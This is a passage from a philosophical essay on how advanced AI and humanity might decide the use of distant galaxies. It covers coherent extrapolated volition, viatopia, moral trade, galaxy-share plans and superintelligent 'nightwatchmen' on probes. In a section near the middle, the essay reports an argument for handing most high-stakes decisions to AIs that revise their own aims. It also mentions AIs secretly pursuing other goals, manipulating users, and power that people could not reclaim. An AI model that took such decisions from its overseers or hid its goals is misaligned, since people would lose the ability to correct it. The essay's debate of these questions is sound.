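Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, and then argue against, a related ideal they call easygoing liberalism. An easygoing liberal mainly wants people to be able to live the lives they choose, and cares less about what those lives are. On this view, abundance and individual freedom are basically enough, and common-sense utopia is at least most of the way to the best possible future.

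Easygoing liberalism doesn't guarantee that the galaxies stay empty, because people in common-sense utopia may live beyond Earth if they choose. If a few thousand of them want to leave and raise large families, an AI that respects everyone's choices has no obvious grounds for stopping them, and Narveson's view provides none either, as long as they don't harm anybody. Their descendants could eventually fill many galaxies. The argument from authority rules out an AI settling the universe on its own initiative, but people could still do it themselves or ask the AI to help.

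It also doesn't show that empty galaxies are no loss. Even if the adviser's clients are making a terrible mistake by not giving to the charity, she still has to leave their savings alone.

### How much one person can use

The argument from satiation is about what people want for themselves. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, claims that most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have met their core needs and desires. He gives no data, but the claim matches ordinary experience fairly well. People don't need astronomical resources to have friends or feel safe, for example.

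In 2003, Bostrom acknowledged that extra resources may add little to a person's wellbeing, noting that Bill Gates didn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he thought future technology might give people new ways to turn resources into wellbeing, such as living for billions of subjective years or greatly expanding their minds. He saw no clear reason why the benefits would have to diminish sharply. If they don't, someone who cares only about existing people could still think those people have an astronomical amount to gain.

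The benefits could even diminish without running out. Suppose that each doubling of a person's lifespan is worth as much to them as the last. Going from 80 years to a billion takes about 24 doublings. If lifespan could grow in proportion to resources, going from one galaxy to twenty billion would add another 34. Each extra galaxy would benefit the person less than the one before, but together they would still be worth more to the person than the extension from 80 years to a billion.

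It is unclear whether minds can use such quantities. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked about "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with a vastly greater capacity for wellbeing than any human. Many were sceptical, some because they doubted that capacity for wellbeing grows in proportion to computing power. A signal also takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a mind spread across the galaxy would think extremely slowly. A mind that wants to think quickly may be able to use only about one star system.

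A longer life is harder to dismiss as a reason for wanting more resources. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov imagines a future in which AIs keep nearly everything and leave humanity a tiny share. He argues that even if life there were excellent, so small a share would limit how far people could grow and how long they and their civilisations could last. Stars burn out and protons may decay, so a civilisation with a fixed stock of matter eventually has to shrink or end.

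This is true, but the limit could be very far away. The Sun gives off about thirty trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, and it should shine for roughly another five billion years. If a society could store that energy, a hundred billion people, each using a thousand times as much as people do today, could live on it for around 10¹⁹ years, about a billion times the present age of the universe. Nobody knows how to store energy on that scale, or whether it would last. Still, Arel's satisficers would probably settle for much less.

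Someone who wants their society to last *as long as possible* would always want more resources. If the society uses energy at a steady rate, twice the fuel lasts twice as long, so this preference is linear in resources even though the population never grows. Frick's hope for humanity's survival seems to have the same implication. Someone who shares it might want the AI to gather fuel from other stars without wanting to fill them with people.

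Most of the reachable galaxies would be of little help even then. Nesov notes that galaxies within a cluster held together by gravity will stay in contact, while the expansion of space carries the clusters apart. People who remained in our own cluster could probably use the matter there, but hauling fuel back from billions of light years away would at best take a long time and a lot of energy. Self-interest may well justify using more than one solar system, but it is a much weaker reason for using twenty billion galaxies.

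Some people might want copies of themselves, and a wish for as many copies as possible has no natural stopping point. This wish may not be self-interested. One commenter on Nesov's post regarded a copy as something like a twin and didn't care about it the way people care about their own survival. If a copy is like a twin, someone who wants a trillion copies wants a trillion other people to exist. A preference-satisfying AI would have to give weight to that wish, even though a person-affecting view gives no weight to the happiness of those possible people.

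Rivalry is insatiable in a different way. If two people each want to own more galaxies than the other, they will keep claiming galaxies until none are left. But doubling what each of them owns wouldn't change who has more, so neither would be better off. Rivalry therefore can't explain why leaving galaxies unused would be a loss, though it might explain why they get used.

For people alive now, timing may matter more than the number of galaxies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to build superintelligence if only existing people count. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because without the technology everyone alive will die anyway. This holds even when his models give additional years of life less and less value. In a discussion of the paper, he said that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered,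 though it might form part of a more complex view. An AI that cared only about existing people could therefore hurry to extend their lives while being indifferent to other galaxies.

### People who want the cosmos left alone

Some people would go further than calling empty galaxies no loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that certain environmentalists and people focused on preventing suffering could see settling other star systems as a moral catastrophe, however fairly people divided them up. These people might think the only good outcome is to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve.

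Unlike Ana and Ben, whose preferences are silent about the galaxy, a preservationist prefers the empty galaxy to the full one and might give up something to keep it empty. This preference may even be linear.

The environmental and suffering-focused motives can lead to different instructions. Suppose unconscious machines were about to take apart a lifeless planet. An environmentalist might object, but someone concerned only with suffering would have no reason to. If the planet were instead full of wild animals in pain, the person concerned with suffering might want the AI to intervene, and the environmentalist might want it to keep out.

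The person-affecting view can lead to the suffering-focused position. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a button that creates Zeke, whose life will consist of sixty years of suffering and no happiness. The view forbids pressing it, although it never requires anyone to create a happy person. Now suppose an AI settles a galaxy with ten billion people, and one in a million has a life as bad as Zeke's. Those ten thousand lives count against the plan, while the happiness of the others doesn't count in its favour. So the view, which started out neutral about new people, now seems to give a reason to leave the galaxy empty.

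The same reasoning seems to count against having children on Earth, since any child might turn out to be miserable. Frick replies that the risk to any particular child is tiny, while a ban on having children would place a large and certain burden on people who want to be parents. But in a galaxy that nobody cares about, there are no would-be parents to bear that burden. So Frick's defence of having children doesn't obviously extend to an AI that creates people there on its own initiative.

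Preservationists may also need an AI to do more than leave the galaxies alone, since other people might settle them later. To keep the galaxies empty, the AI might have to send probes to every one and turn settlers away for billions of years. That would put it in conflict with the easygoing liberals, who would let the settlers in.

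## The view that people should think first and decide later

Unlike preservationists and easygoing liberals, most people don't know what they want done with the galaxies, because they have never needed an opinion. On the third view, their silence is provisional, since they would probably form an opinion if they learned more and thought about the question for long enough. An AI therefore shouldn't treat their silence as a wish to leave the galaxies empty, or as permission to do whatever it likes with them. It should work out what they would want, or give them time to work it out themselves.

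The view is more plausible for some kinds of silence than for others. Someone who has never considered the question can consider it. A scope-insensitive person who notices that they value a billion happy galaxies hardly more than one may decide that this is a mistake. But Ben, who cares about both untouched nature and happy lives, could study both for a thousand years and still have no rate for trading one against the other. And Ana might be just as indifferent after reflecting as before, in which case indifference was already her answer.

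### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment. It begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

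Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everybody alive, and to much harder questions. The AI would start with a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the task required, and predict how the person's wishes would change under four conditions:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster and better, so that they notice solutions they would now miss.
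- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
- They have grown up further together, since people form their views partly by living and arguing with each other.

People would also have a say in which of their desires the AI took into account.

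Next, the AI would judge how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures for this. *Spread* is high when the prediction could come out in many different ways. *Muddle* is high when a person's wishes conflict, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are today. People would accept a short-distance wish as soon as they heard the explanation, but a long-distance one might make no sense to them.

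Only then would the AI combine everyone's wishes and act on those that many people clearly share and few strongly oppose. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%.

The AI would wait where the predicted wishes disagree. In a remark in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says it should act only on the coherent parts of those wishes. If people's wishes could settle on several outcomes, it should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself. If the whole prediction became too chaotic, it should stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

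Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, an 80% chance that wiser people would want the galaxies full of life might not be enough for the AI to start filling them, though it might be enough to stop others from using them up. (Within two days he had decided that rules like these didn't belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo.)

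People might also have no preference about what happens to some galaxy, however long they think about it. The AI would then have nothing to act on and would presumably leave that galaxy alone. It would also leave alone a galaxy that people disagreed about, so the two might look the same for a long time. But if somebody tried to claim one of them, the AI would have a reason to protect it only if people might still want it for something else.

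The starting design extrapolates only people who are alive now. Yudkowsky says he values the octillions of people who might one day live among the stars, but they get no vote and count only if the living would care about them after growing wiser. He admits that this could go badly if, say, only 20% of people turned out to be kind. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, since this wouldn't harm the voters. Distant galaxies seem a likely place for such neglect.

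Yudkowsky refuses to rule this out in advance, because he thinks programmers who wrote their own morality into the AI would be taking over the world. He would at most let them appoint a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but couldn't change what it was going to do.

### AIs that correct the people they serve

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, wants AIs to take a more active part in the thinking. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai considers the possibility that our universe is a simulation inside a much bigger one, or that our choices could otherwise affect universes with far more resources than ours. Twenty billion galaxies would then be a small part of what our choices could affect.

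That is very speculative, but Dai's practical conclusion doesn't depend much on it. People could lose enormous value through a philosophical mistake, such as overlooking a possibility or misjudging the value of some unfamiliar kind of being, and no experiment would reveal the mistake. Dai therefore wants AIs to be as competent at philosophy as they are at other things, so that they can help correct their users' errors rather than just defer to them. An AI that simply satisfied its users' present preferences would defer to their ideas about other galaxies even if those ideas were badly thought out.

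AIs may not turn out this way by default. Dai has warned in online discussions that training an AI takes huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and that philosophy offers too little of either. AIs might therefore get much better at mathematics, programming and manipulating people than at philosophy. They could even slow philosophy down by producing plausible bad arguments, or by persuading users who have bad ideas that those ideas are good.

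It may not be enough for AIs to supply arguments and leave the conclusions to people. Every argument invites counterarguments, which invite further replies, so the number of arguments grows exponentially, and philosophers who have read the same ones still disagree. Different AIs might also tell different people different things, and Dai wonders what answers the chatbot Grok will give its owner, Elon Musk. (Dai does see one reason for hope, which is that philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results, so AI might speed up their work more than it speeds up science.)

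The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) draws a bolder conclusion in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. AIs could be more virtuous than people, since designers can aim at virtue and evolution didn't. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up when technology changes very quickly. They would do moral philosophy and change their aims when they found good arguments for doing so, rather than just carry out a tidied-up version of present human values.

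The argument depends on how much could be lost by getting the philosophy wrong. One rival to the total view is the critical-level view, on which an extra happy life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the best future on the critical-level view might achieve about 1% of the value possible on the total view. The best future on the total view might be bad on the critical-level view, if most of its inhabitants fell below the threshold. People seem unlikely to settle this correctly on their own, and if an AI told them the answer, they might ignore it. They have already made most of the moral changes they don't much mind making, so they are likely to dislike the advice they still need.

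If there is no correct answer, the AIs would act as a kind of parliament. Suppose that after reflecting, 50% of people would accept the total view, 30% a person-affecting view and 20% a critical-level view. The AIs would divide influence among the views in those proportions. Bentham's Bulldog guesses, with no calculation to support either figure, that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best possible future, and that a future nobody guided would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise.

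The blogger wouldn't hand power to AIs yet, and would first want strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should also be far more intelligent than people, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have handled lower-stakes decisions well, such as running a company. They should be good at philosophy and unwilling to lock in their current values. Philosophical ability may be the hardest of these to check. The blogger suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks, but philosophers would probably find it easier to judge how well an AI argues than whether it has reached the right conclusion about population ethics.

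One objection is that this takes decisions away from people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, and that humans might ignore their interests. Besides, people don't care much about using a large share of the universe. They could keep the solar system and much more, and leave the rest to the AIs.

The second part of that reply is in tension with the idea that silence is provisional. If people might come to care about the galaxies after thinking about them, their lack of interest today is a poor reason to give the galaxies away. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally want an early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But it's hard to see how people could take power back from far more capable AIs unless the AIs were willing to return it.

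### How much reflection can settle

Yudkowsky's proposal works best if people's reflections lead to roughly the same place. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons for doubting that they would. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People may agree now only because nobody has walked very far yet. Almost everyone values health and wealth, for example, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Once technology had provided plenty of both, people would have to decide what they wanted them for.

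Suppose that two people reflect for ages and both become classical utilitarians, who want there to be as much happiness as possible. They still need to agree on which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently and which experiences are best, including many that no one has ever had. Unless there is an objective truth to guide them, Forethought sees no reason why they should give the same answers. The number of possible answers is astronomical, and shared human preferences are far too weak to lead both people to the same one.

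Forethought considers it less likely than it sounds that humans would agree with each other while aliens and AIs disagreed with them. If the best use of the cosmos is a very narrow target, common human nature won't be enough to lead everyone to it. Anything strong enough to do so, such as one moral view having much better arguments than the others, might well persuade aliens and AIs too.

People would also have to choose a method of reflecting, including how much to trust their intuitions when a simple theory contradicts them and how far to move from their original opinions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked for a way to make these choices that isn't arbitrary, and he finds problems with each candidate. Giving people all the facts doesn't tell them how to weigh one value against another, and they might end up with different values if they learned the same facts in a different order.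 If they use whatever method they now prefer, they may be torn between methods or mistaken about which is best. If their idealised selves choose the method, somebody must already have chosen a method for producing those selves. Approval from the people who have been through a method isn't enough to justify it, because sufficiently thorough brainwashing would also win their approval.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. The ordinary Carlsmith can't follow its reasons and would rather have happy puppies. The being may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about, and he doubts that any fact settles which. He concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their idealised selves. This is especially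 hard for questions about galaxies, because people have few opinions to check the advice against. Fred can recognise his better self in the man who doesn't want to kill Steve, but he might not know whether to trust a better self who wanted a galaxy full of light.

People might also refuse their idealised self's advice. Forethought asks the reader to imagine buying a birthday present for their partner. You may suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would no longer see why your partner should matter more than a stranger. Most people presumably wouldn't give the money to a stranger for that reason. Hearing the idealised self's reasons might not help, because they could be as hard to understand as online privacy would be for a Sumerian priest. Other people would accept only reflection that left certain beliefs alone, such as their religion or their environmentalism. People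 might find even an objective moral truth so strange that they ignored it or preferred not to learn it.

Yudkowsky accepts that reflection might lead to different endpoints depending on where it starts, and he doesn't mind as long as each is a nice place to live. This is reassuring if common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future can be, because it then hardly matters which endpoint people reach. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the best uses of matter are far better than almost all the others, a pleasant endpoint could still lose nearly all the value the future could have had.

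Some defences of reflection are less demanding. Carlsmith thinks few if any of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium, so reflection might rule out many uses of the galaxies even if it never identified the best one. One reader of his essay suggested taking small steps, with each slightly wiser version of a person choosing the next improvement. The first steps might just remove the risk of extinction and the worst conflicts. The same reader admitted that this approach helps less once only the hard questions remain.

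Forethought hopes that some people will converge on the right view, even if most don't, and will be able to trade with the others to get what they want. MacAskill's personal estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, used to be less than 1% of what it could be. Partly because of the possibility of such trade, he has raised it, but only to between 5% and 10%.

### Whether the decision can wait

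Galaxies move permanently out of reach while people reflect. At the rate Ord calculated, ten thousand years of deliberation, roughly twice as long as people have been writing, would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about two millionths.

Stars also burn fuel while people think, and this loss worried Bostrom. Even so, he calculated that on the total view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for one billion, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. At the same rate, reducing the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would make up for a delay of ten thousand years.

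Bostrom compared delay with the risk of never settling the galaxies, but a similar calculation applies to the risk of using them badly. Suppose the future is on course to achieve 10% of its possible value, the top of MacAskill's range, and reflection would raise this to 11%. That would make the future a tenth more valuable, which would justify waiting about 100 million years, again assuming a billion usable years.

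Someone who gives moral weight only to people who already exist has more reason to hurry, but an AI could cure diseases this century and leave the decision about distant galaxies for later.

The greater danger is that a government or company able to build Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could claim most of the cosmos while everybody else was still discussing what to do with it. Forethought lists early lock-in among the things that could prevent a good future even if nearly everyone later came to want one. An orderly division could also cause lock-in. Yudkowsky refused to start by giving each person whatever they individually wanted, because he thought people could move from a joint decision to separate ones but not back again. If everyone received two galaxies on the first day, a later generation that thought this was a terrible mistake might be unable to undo it.

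However, people could send probes to claim the galaxies early and choose a use for them much later, provided that the probes waited for instructions. If a probe set off at 99% of light speed for a galaxy a billion light years away, a message sent at light speed could leave up to about ten million years later and still arrive first. But whoever built the probes would also decide whose instructions they followed, so people would have to settle that before the launch.

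Waiting could also make agreement harder. Forethought notes that if people struck a bargain now, many might get most of what they wanted from goods they would soon have enough of. Once everyone was extremely rich, their remaining wants might be the ones with no limit. People's values would also change in the meantime, and not necessarily through careful thought. Some ideas spread because they are catchy, and a few might be almost impossible to give up.

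### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill proposes a way to keep the choice open. He defines viatopia ("by way of this place") as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future might be. He thinks a society can prepare for an unknown destination, much as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open. Viatopia could take the form of the "long reflection" that he and Ord had previously promoted, a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what the most flourishing society would be.

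MacAskill contrasts his proposal with two alternatives. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations, and he expects ours would too. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, as Popper recommended. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this but doubts it would be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. It wouldn't settle, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

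His provisional list of what viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People should also be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time. Many different futures should remain possible, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn.

A commenter asked when aiming for viatopia would recommend anything different from solving problems one by one, since both approaches favour wealth and safety. They may differ on early space settlement. Sending a probe to an empty galaxy could close off options that viatopia is supposed to preserve, but people working through the most urgent problems might never address it because it harms nobody today. Preventing it would take a rule that bound everyone capable of launching a probe, perhaps for thousands of years. That rule would itself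 be a kind of lock-in, unless people could repeal it once they had decided what to do.

Dai doubts that two of the conditions are achievable. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether the better ones were winning. Dai also thinks the vast majority of people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. AI may not help enough, and could make matters worse. Dai sees morality as partly a competition for status, which people rarely discuss because admitting to it would lower their status. Dai believes that overcoming these problems would take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, and that the breakthrough would have to convince everyone.

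Viatopia doesn't seem to need that much at the start. People who disagree about how to reason can still agree not to give away something they own together, just as heirs who can't agree what to do with a house can agree not to sell it yet. But they would eventually have to decide, and then they would face Dai's problem in full.

Dai would prefer to pause AI development now and use the time to work on metaphilosophy and on making AIs better philosophers. Someone in the same discussion thought a pause might be ten times as useful if it came later, when AI could help with the work. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would set a precedent and make the next one easier. Without an early pause, the AIs available during the later one might be able to speed up almost everything except philosophy.

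## The view that the cosmos can be divided between modest and ambitious aims

The fourth view is that people with modest aims and people with ambitious ones should divide the cosmos between them. Someone who wants a good life in the solar system hardly competes with someone who wants the universe to hold as much happiness as possible, and there are so many galaxies that both could have nearly everything they want. People who disagree about how to use the galaxies may therefore never have to settle the disagreement.

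In an example from Forethought, most people think a common-sense utopia is about as good as the future can be, while a small group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the minority fills all the other galaxies within reach. The minority gives up only one galaxy in twenty billion, which is more room than the majority needs.

Bostrom's older idea of keeping the Milky Way for humans while an AI turns the rest into hedonium divides the cosmos in the same way. Haggstrom objected that anyone who adds up value can't dismiss the loss of a galaxy full of happiness just because there are plenty of others. This objection is weaker when the division is an agreement, because the utilitarians in Forethought's example would give up the Milky Way in return for the consent of people who might otherwise keep them out of all the other galaxies.

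### Why silence can make agreement cheap

Moral trade is an exchange in which parties with different values each get more of what they value. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Trade can get someone most of what they want even if they aren't especially powerful. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could probably get most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

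Total utilitarians might acquire galaxies in much the same way, though the price would depend on why the owners' preferences are silent. Ana, who is indifferent between an empty galaxy and a full one, should accept any payment for letting someone fill hers. Ben may have no rate at which he would trade either nature or happy lives for money, so a slightly better offer might not persuade him. A scope-insensitive owner might keep one galaxy and gladly sell the rest. Someone who had never considered the question might sell at once and later regret it.

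The modest aims could also receive much more than the Milky Way with little loss to the ambitious ones. If 99 galaxies were enough to achieve 99% of everything the modest aims call for, setting those galaxies aside would reduce the value achievable on a linear view by about one part in 200 million. Forethought, which is unsure which moral view is right, concludes that we should try to give the easily satisfied views their small share.

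People could also gain from trade because they care about different places or times. A probe needs more than ten billion years to reach a galaxy that is now ten billion light years away, so anyone who is even slightly impatient should be willing to swap that galaxy for something closer. Some people will be more willing than others to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Some trades needn't involve territory. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and treating those minds well takes few resources, the few who do care could give everyone else something in exchange for doing it.

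### Two and a half galaxies each

Forethought's example doesn't specify who initially owned the galaxies. Suppose a treaty divides the twenty billion galaxies equally among about eight billion people, so each person gets 2.5. Suppose also that 1% of people are total utilitarians and nobody else has any view about galaxies. The utilitarians then own 200 million galaxies. If they can acquire nearly all the others, they will have about a hundred times as many, and on a linear view the future will be about a hundred times as good.

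Whether the preservationists can get what they want depends on what the other 7.92 billion owners do. Doing nothing is easiest, and an owner who leaves 2.5 galaxies idle unintentionally satisfies the preservationists, at least until someone else occupies those galaxies.

Owners could also sell their galaxies. One online estimate starts from the roughly $500 trillion of assets that people own today. If all the reachable galaxies together were worth that much, each would cost $25,000. The price could be far lower, but the estimate sets a floor of about $250, on the grounds that a later government would call anything lower manifestly unfair and reverse the sale. At $250 each, the reachable galaxies would cost $5 trillion in total, less than a third of what the world's billionaires own.

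In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario that ends with people receiving shares of the cosmos, one commenter doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Most owners would presumably care a little about their slice of the universe, and some would want to keep it so that new forms of life could worship them there. The estimate above suggests that the outcome depends on how much owners care. The billionaires could buy all the galaxies if owners would accept $250 for each, but only about 3% of them if owners held out for $25,000.

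Wealth might also make the owners less willing to sell. In the same scenario, AI funds a yearly dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035. Someone with that income might not think $625 is worth the paperwork. Buyers would be richer too and could offer more, but an owner who already has everything money can buy may not want more money, however much is offered. The utilitarians might have to offer something else, such as land on Earth or a promise about how they will treat digital minds.

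Finally, owners could hand the decision to an AI and tell it to do something sensible. Nobody would have sold anything, so there would still formally be eight billion owners. But if most of them relied on a few AI models, the companies that chose those models' default behaviour would be directing most of the reachable universe, perhaps without having thought about it.

So equal ownership at the start guarantees little about who is in charge later. The most likely buyers are rich and patient. Forethought notes that altruists may save more than other people because they can wait to help, and that their share of the world's wealth would then grow. But people can be patient for many reasons. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to buy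 galaxies. For everyone else, the important question is what buyers like him would want the galaxies for.

### What the very rich do with spare money

The hopeful answer, which some of Barnett's commenters gave, is that selfish wants run out once people are extremely rich. Even someone with a faint wish to do good might then devote nearly all of their galaxies to it.

Forethought agrees that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will probably go to the wants that are slowest to be satisfied, but argues that those wants don't have to be altruistic. People might want copies of themselves, or more than a rival has. They might also collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want ever more shrines to themselves, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody.

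Forethought tests the hopeful answer against the behaviour of billionaires, who should already have run out of selfish uses for money. It estimates their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At an assumed return of 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, and they give away about $50 billion, roughly 6% of that. Forethought adds that richer people don't seem to give away a noticeably larger share of their money than others do, and that within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

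The 6% figure depends heavily on the assumed return. At 3% a year, the same gifts would be about 10% of the return, and at 10% they would be about 3%. They are only 0.3% of total wealth. More importantly, the figure doesn't cover what happens to the other 94%. Billionaires can't be spending all of it on luxuries, and much of it presumably goes back into their businesses and investments. Some may go to charity when they die, and some to their children. So the figure shows that the very rich are slow to give, which isn't quite the same as preferring to spend on themselves.

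The figure still counts against the hopeful answer. If people satisfied their selfish wants as quickly as the argument requires, we would expect billionaires to be giving most of their money away quickly, and few are. Forethought says only that the figure "weakly suggests" that greater wealth won't raise the share people spend on altruism, which seems about right.

Even a small share of wealth, spent altruistically, could buy many galaxies if hardly anyone else were bidding. At $250 per galaxy, one year of billionaires' gifts would buy 200 million. If collectors and shrine-builders wanted galaxies too, the price would rise and the altruists would get far fewer.

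### Plans for handing out the galaxies

The most detailed recent proposal is in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, including Ryan Greenblatt, who argued with Barnett. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plans for space are in an epilogue and a supplement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took them out of the main text, fearing that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

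Under the plan, everyone receives a claim on space resources, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. Owners may sell their claims, though one option in the supplement would make them wait first. Another would release the resources in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. In one version, a tenth of the resources goes to people who have behaved altruistically. Slavery and torture would be illegal everywhere. The scenario does not assume that the shares will stay equal, because rich people can offer assets on Earth in exchange for other people's galaxies.

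An online critic objected in July 2026 that this would make today's inequality permanent. The critic thinks that how long a person can live will depend on how much energy they control, so someone with a thousand galaxies will live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. That difference would depend on how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when powerful AI arrived. Russia offers a precedent. After the Soviet Union fell, the government gave ordinary citizens shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the companies. The critic also fears that if people expect the distribution of wealth to become permanent, they will take reckless risks to get rich first and resist any safety measure that might slow them down.

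The critic suggests banning the sale of whatever determines how long people live, as the law already bans selling organs. This might well prevent the Russian outcome, but it would also prevent the moral trade that makes the fourth view attractive. In the equal-shares example, the utilitarians would have only their own 200 million galaxies, while most of the others went unused. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the proceeds home. That is plausible for nearby stars but not for a galaxy billions of light years away.

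A narrower ban might do better. For people who stay near home, a longer life depends mostly on matter in our own cluster of galaxies. The law could forbid them to sell their share of that matter but let them trade the distant galaxies freely. They would still end up owning much less of the universe than the buyers, but they would keep most of what they need for a longer life.

The critic's other suggestion is to allocate only the nearest thousand light years now and each further thousand later, through some fair contest or civic process. People could then correct early mistakes. Commenters pointed out that anyone could win such contests by making copies of themselves, unless the rules treated all the copies as one person. Allocating the whole affectable universe this way would also take about 16.5 million rounds.

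All these plans assume that property rights will still exist. *Dos Capital*, an essay about wealth after AI, lists the other conditions for today's careful investors to end up owning galaxies. Humans have to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions among minds far better than theirs. Governments must not redistribute much, and everyone has to respect private property indefinitely and at any scale. *On Owning Galaxies* describes the idea that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies as a failure of imagination. This scepticism seems reasonable, since the value of a share depends on how willing powerful people or AIs are to honour it.

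### A guard on every probe

Honouring a claim is especially difficult across millions of light years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a trade between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run some hedonium (computation that produces bliss) for Andy, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl can't easily tell whether Andy is cheating, because the two kinds of computation look much the same from a distance. Any evidence of cheating would take about two million years to reach Earl, who would have been running hedonium for nothing in the meantime.

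Anarchy among space settlements could cause worse problems than broken contracts. Settlers might burn up whole stars in a race to claim new territory. Someone might find a way to destroy the universe, if physics allows it, or create suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth. Police from another galaxy would take millions of years to arrive, which would be too late to stop them.

Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI with a very limited job. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property. The *AI 2040* supplement briefly mentions the idea as a way to stop colonies from seizing other people's resources. In Forethought's version, the nightwatchman would always be more powerful than the colony it travelled with. It would inspect factories and computers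 for signs of forbidden activity, and let new probes leave only if they also carried a nightwatchman. People in different galaxies could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract, so Earl would no longer have to trust Andy.

The scheme would be particularly valuable to the modest side. Once the utilitarians had settled their galaxies, they would control about twenty billion times as much matter as the people in the Milky Way. If their descendants wanted one more galaxy, the original agreement might not stop them unless something enforced it. Nightwatchmen could also protect galaxies that their owners had left idle, by stopping settlers elsewhere from setting out for them.

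However, the nightwatchmen would have to be extremely reliable. If there were one for each galaxy and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, about twenty would fail, and one failure might be enough to let somebody destroy the universe, if that is possible. Identical nightwatchmen could all share the same fault. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design was bad. The nightwatchmen might also need to watch every large factory in every settled star system, which some people would find intolerable even if the nightwatchmen behaved well. The first set of rules could last for billions of years, so Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before they write it.

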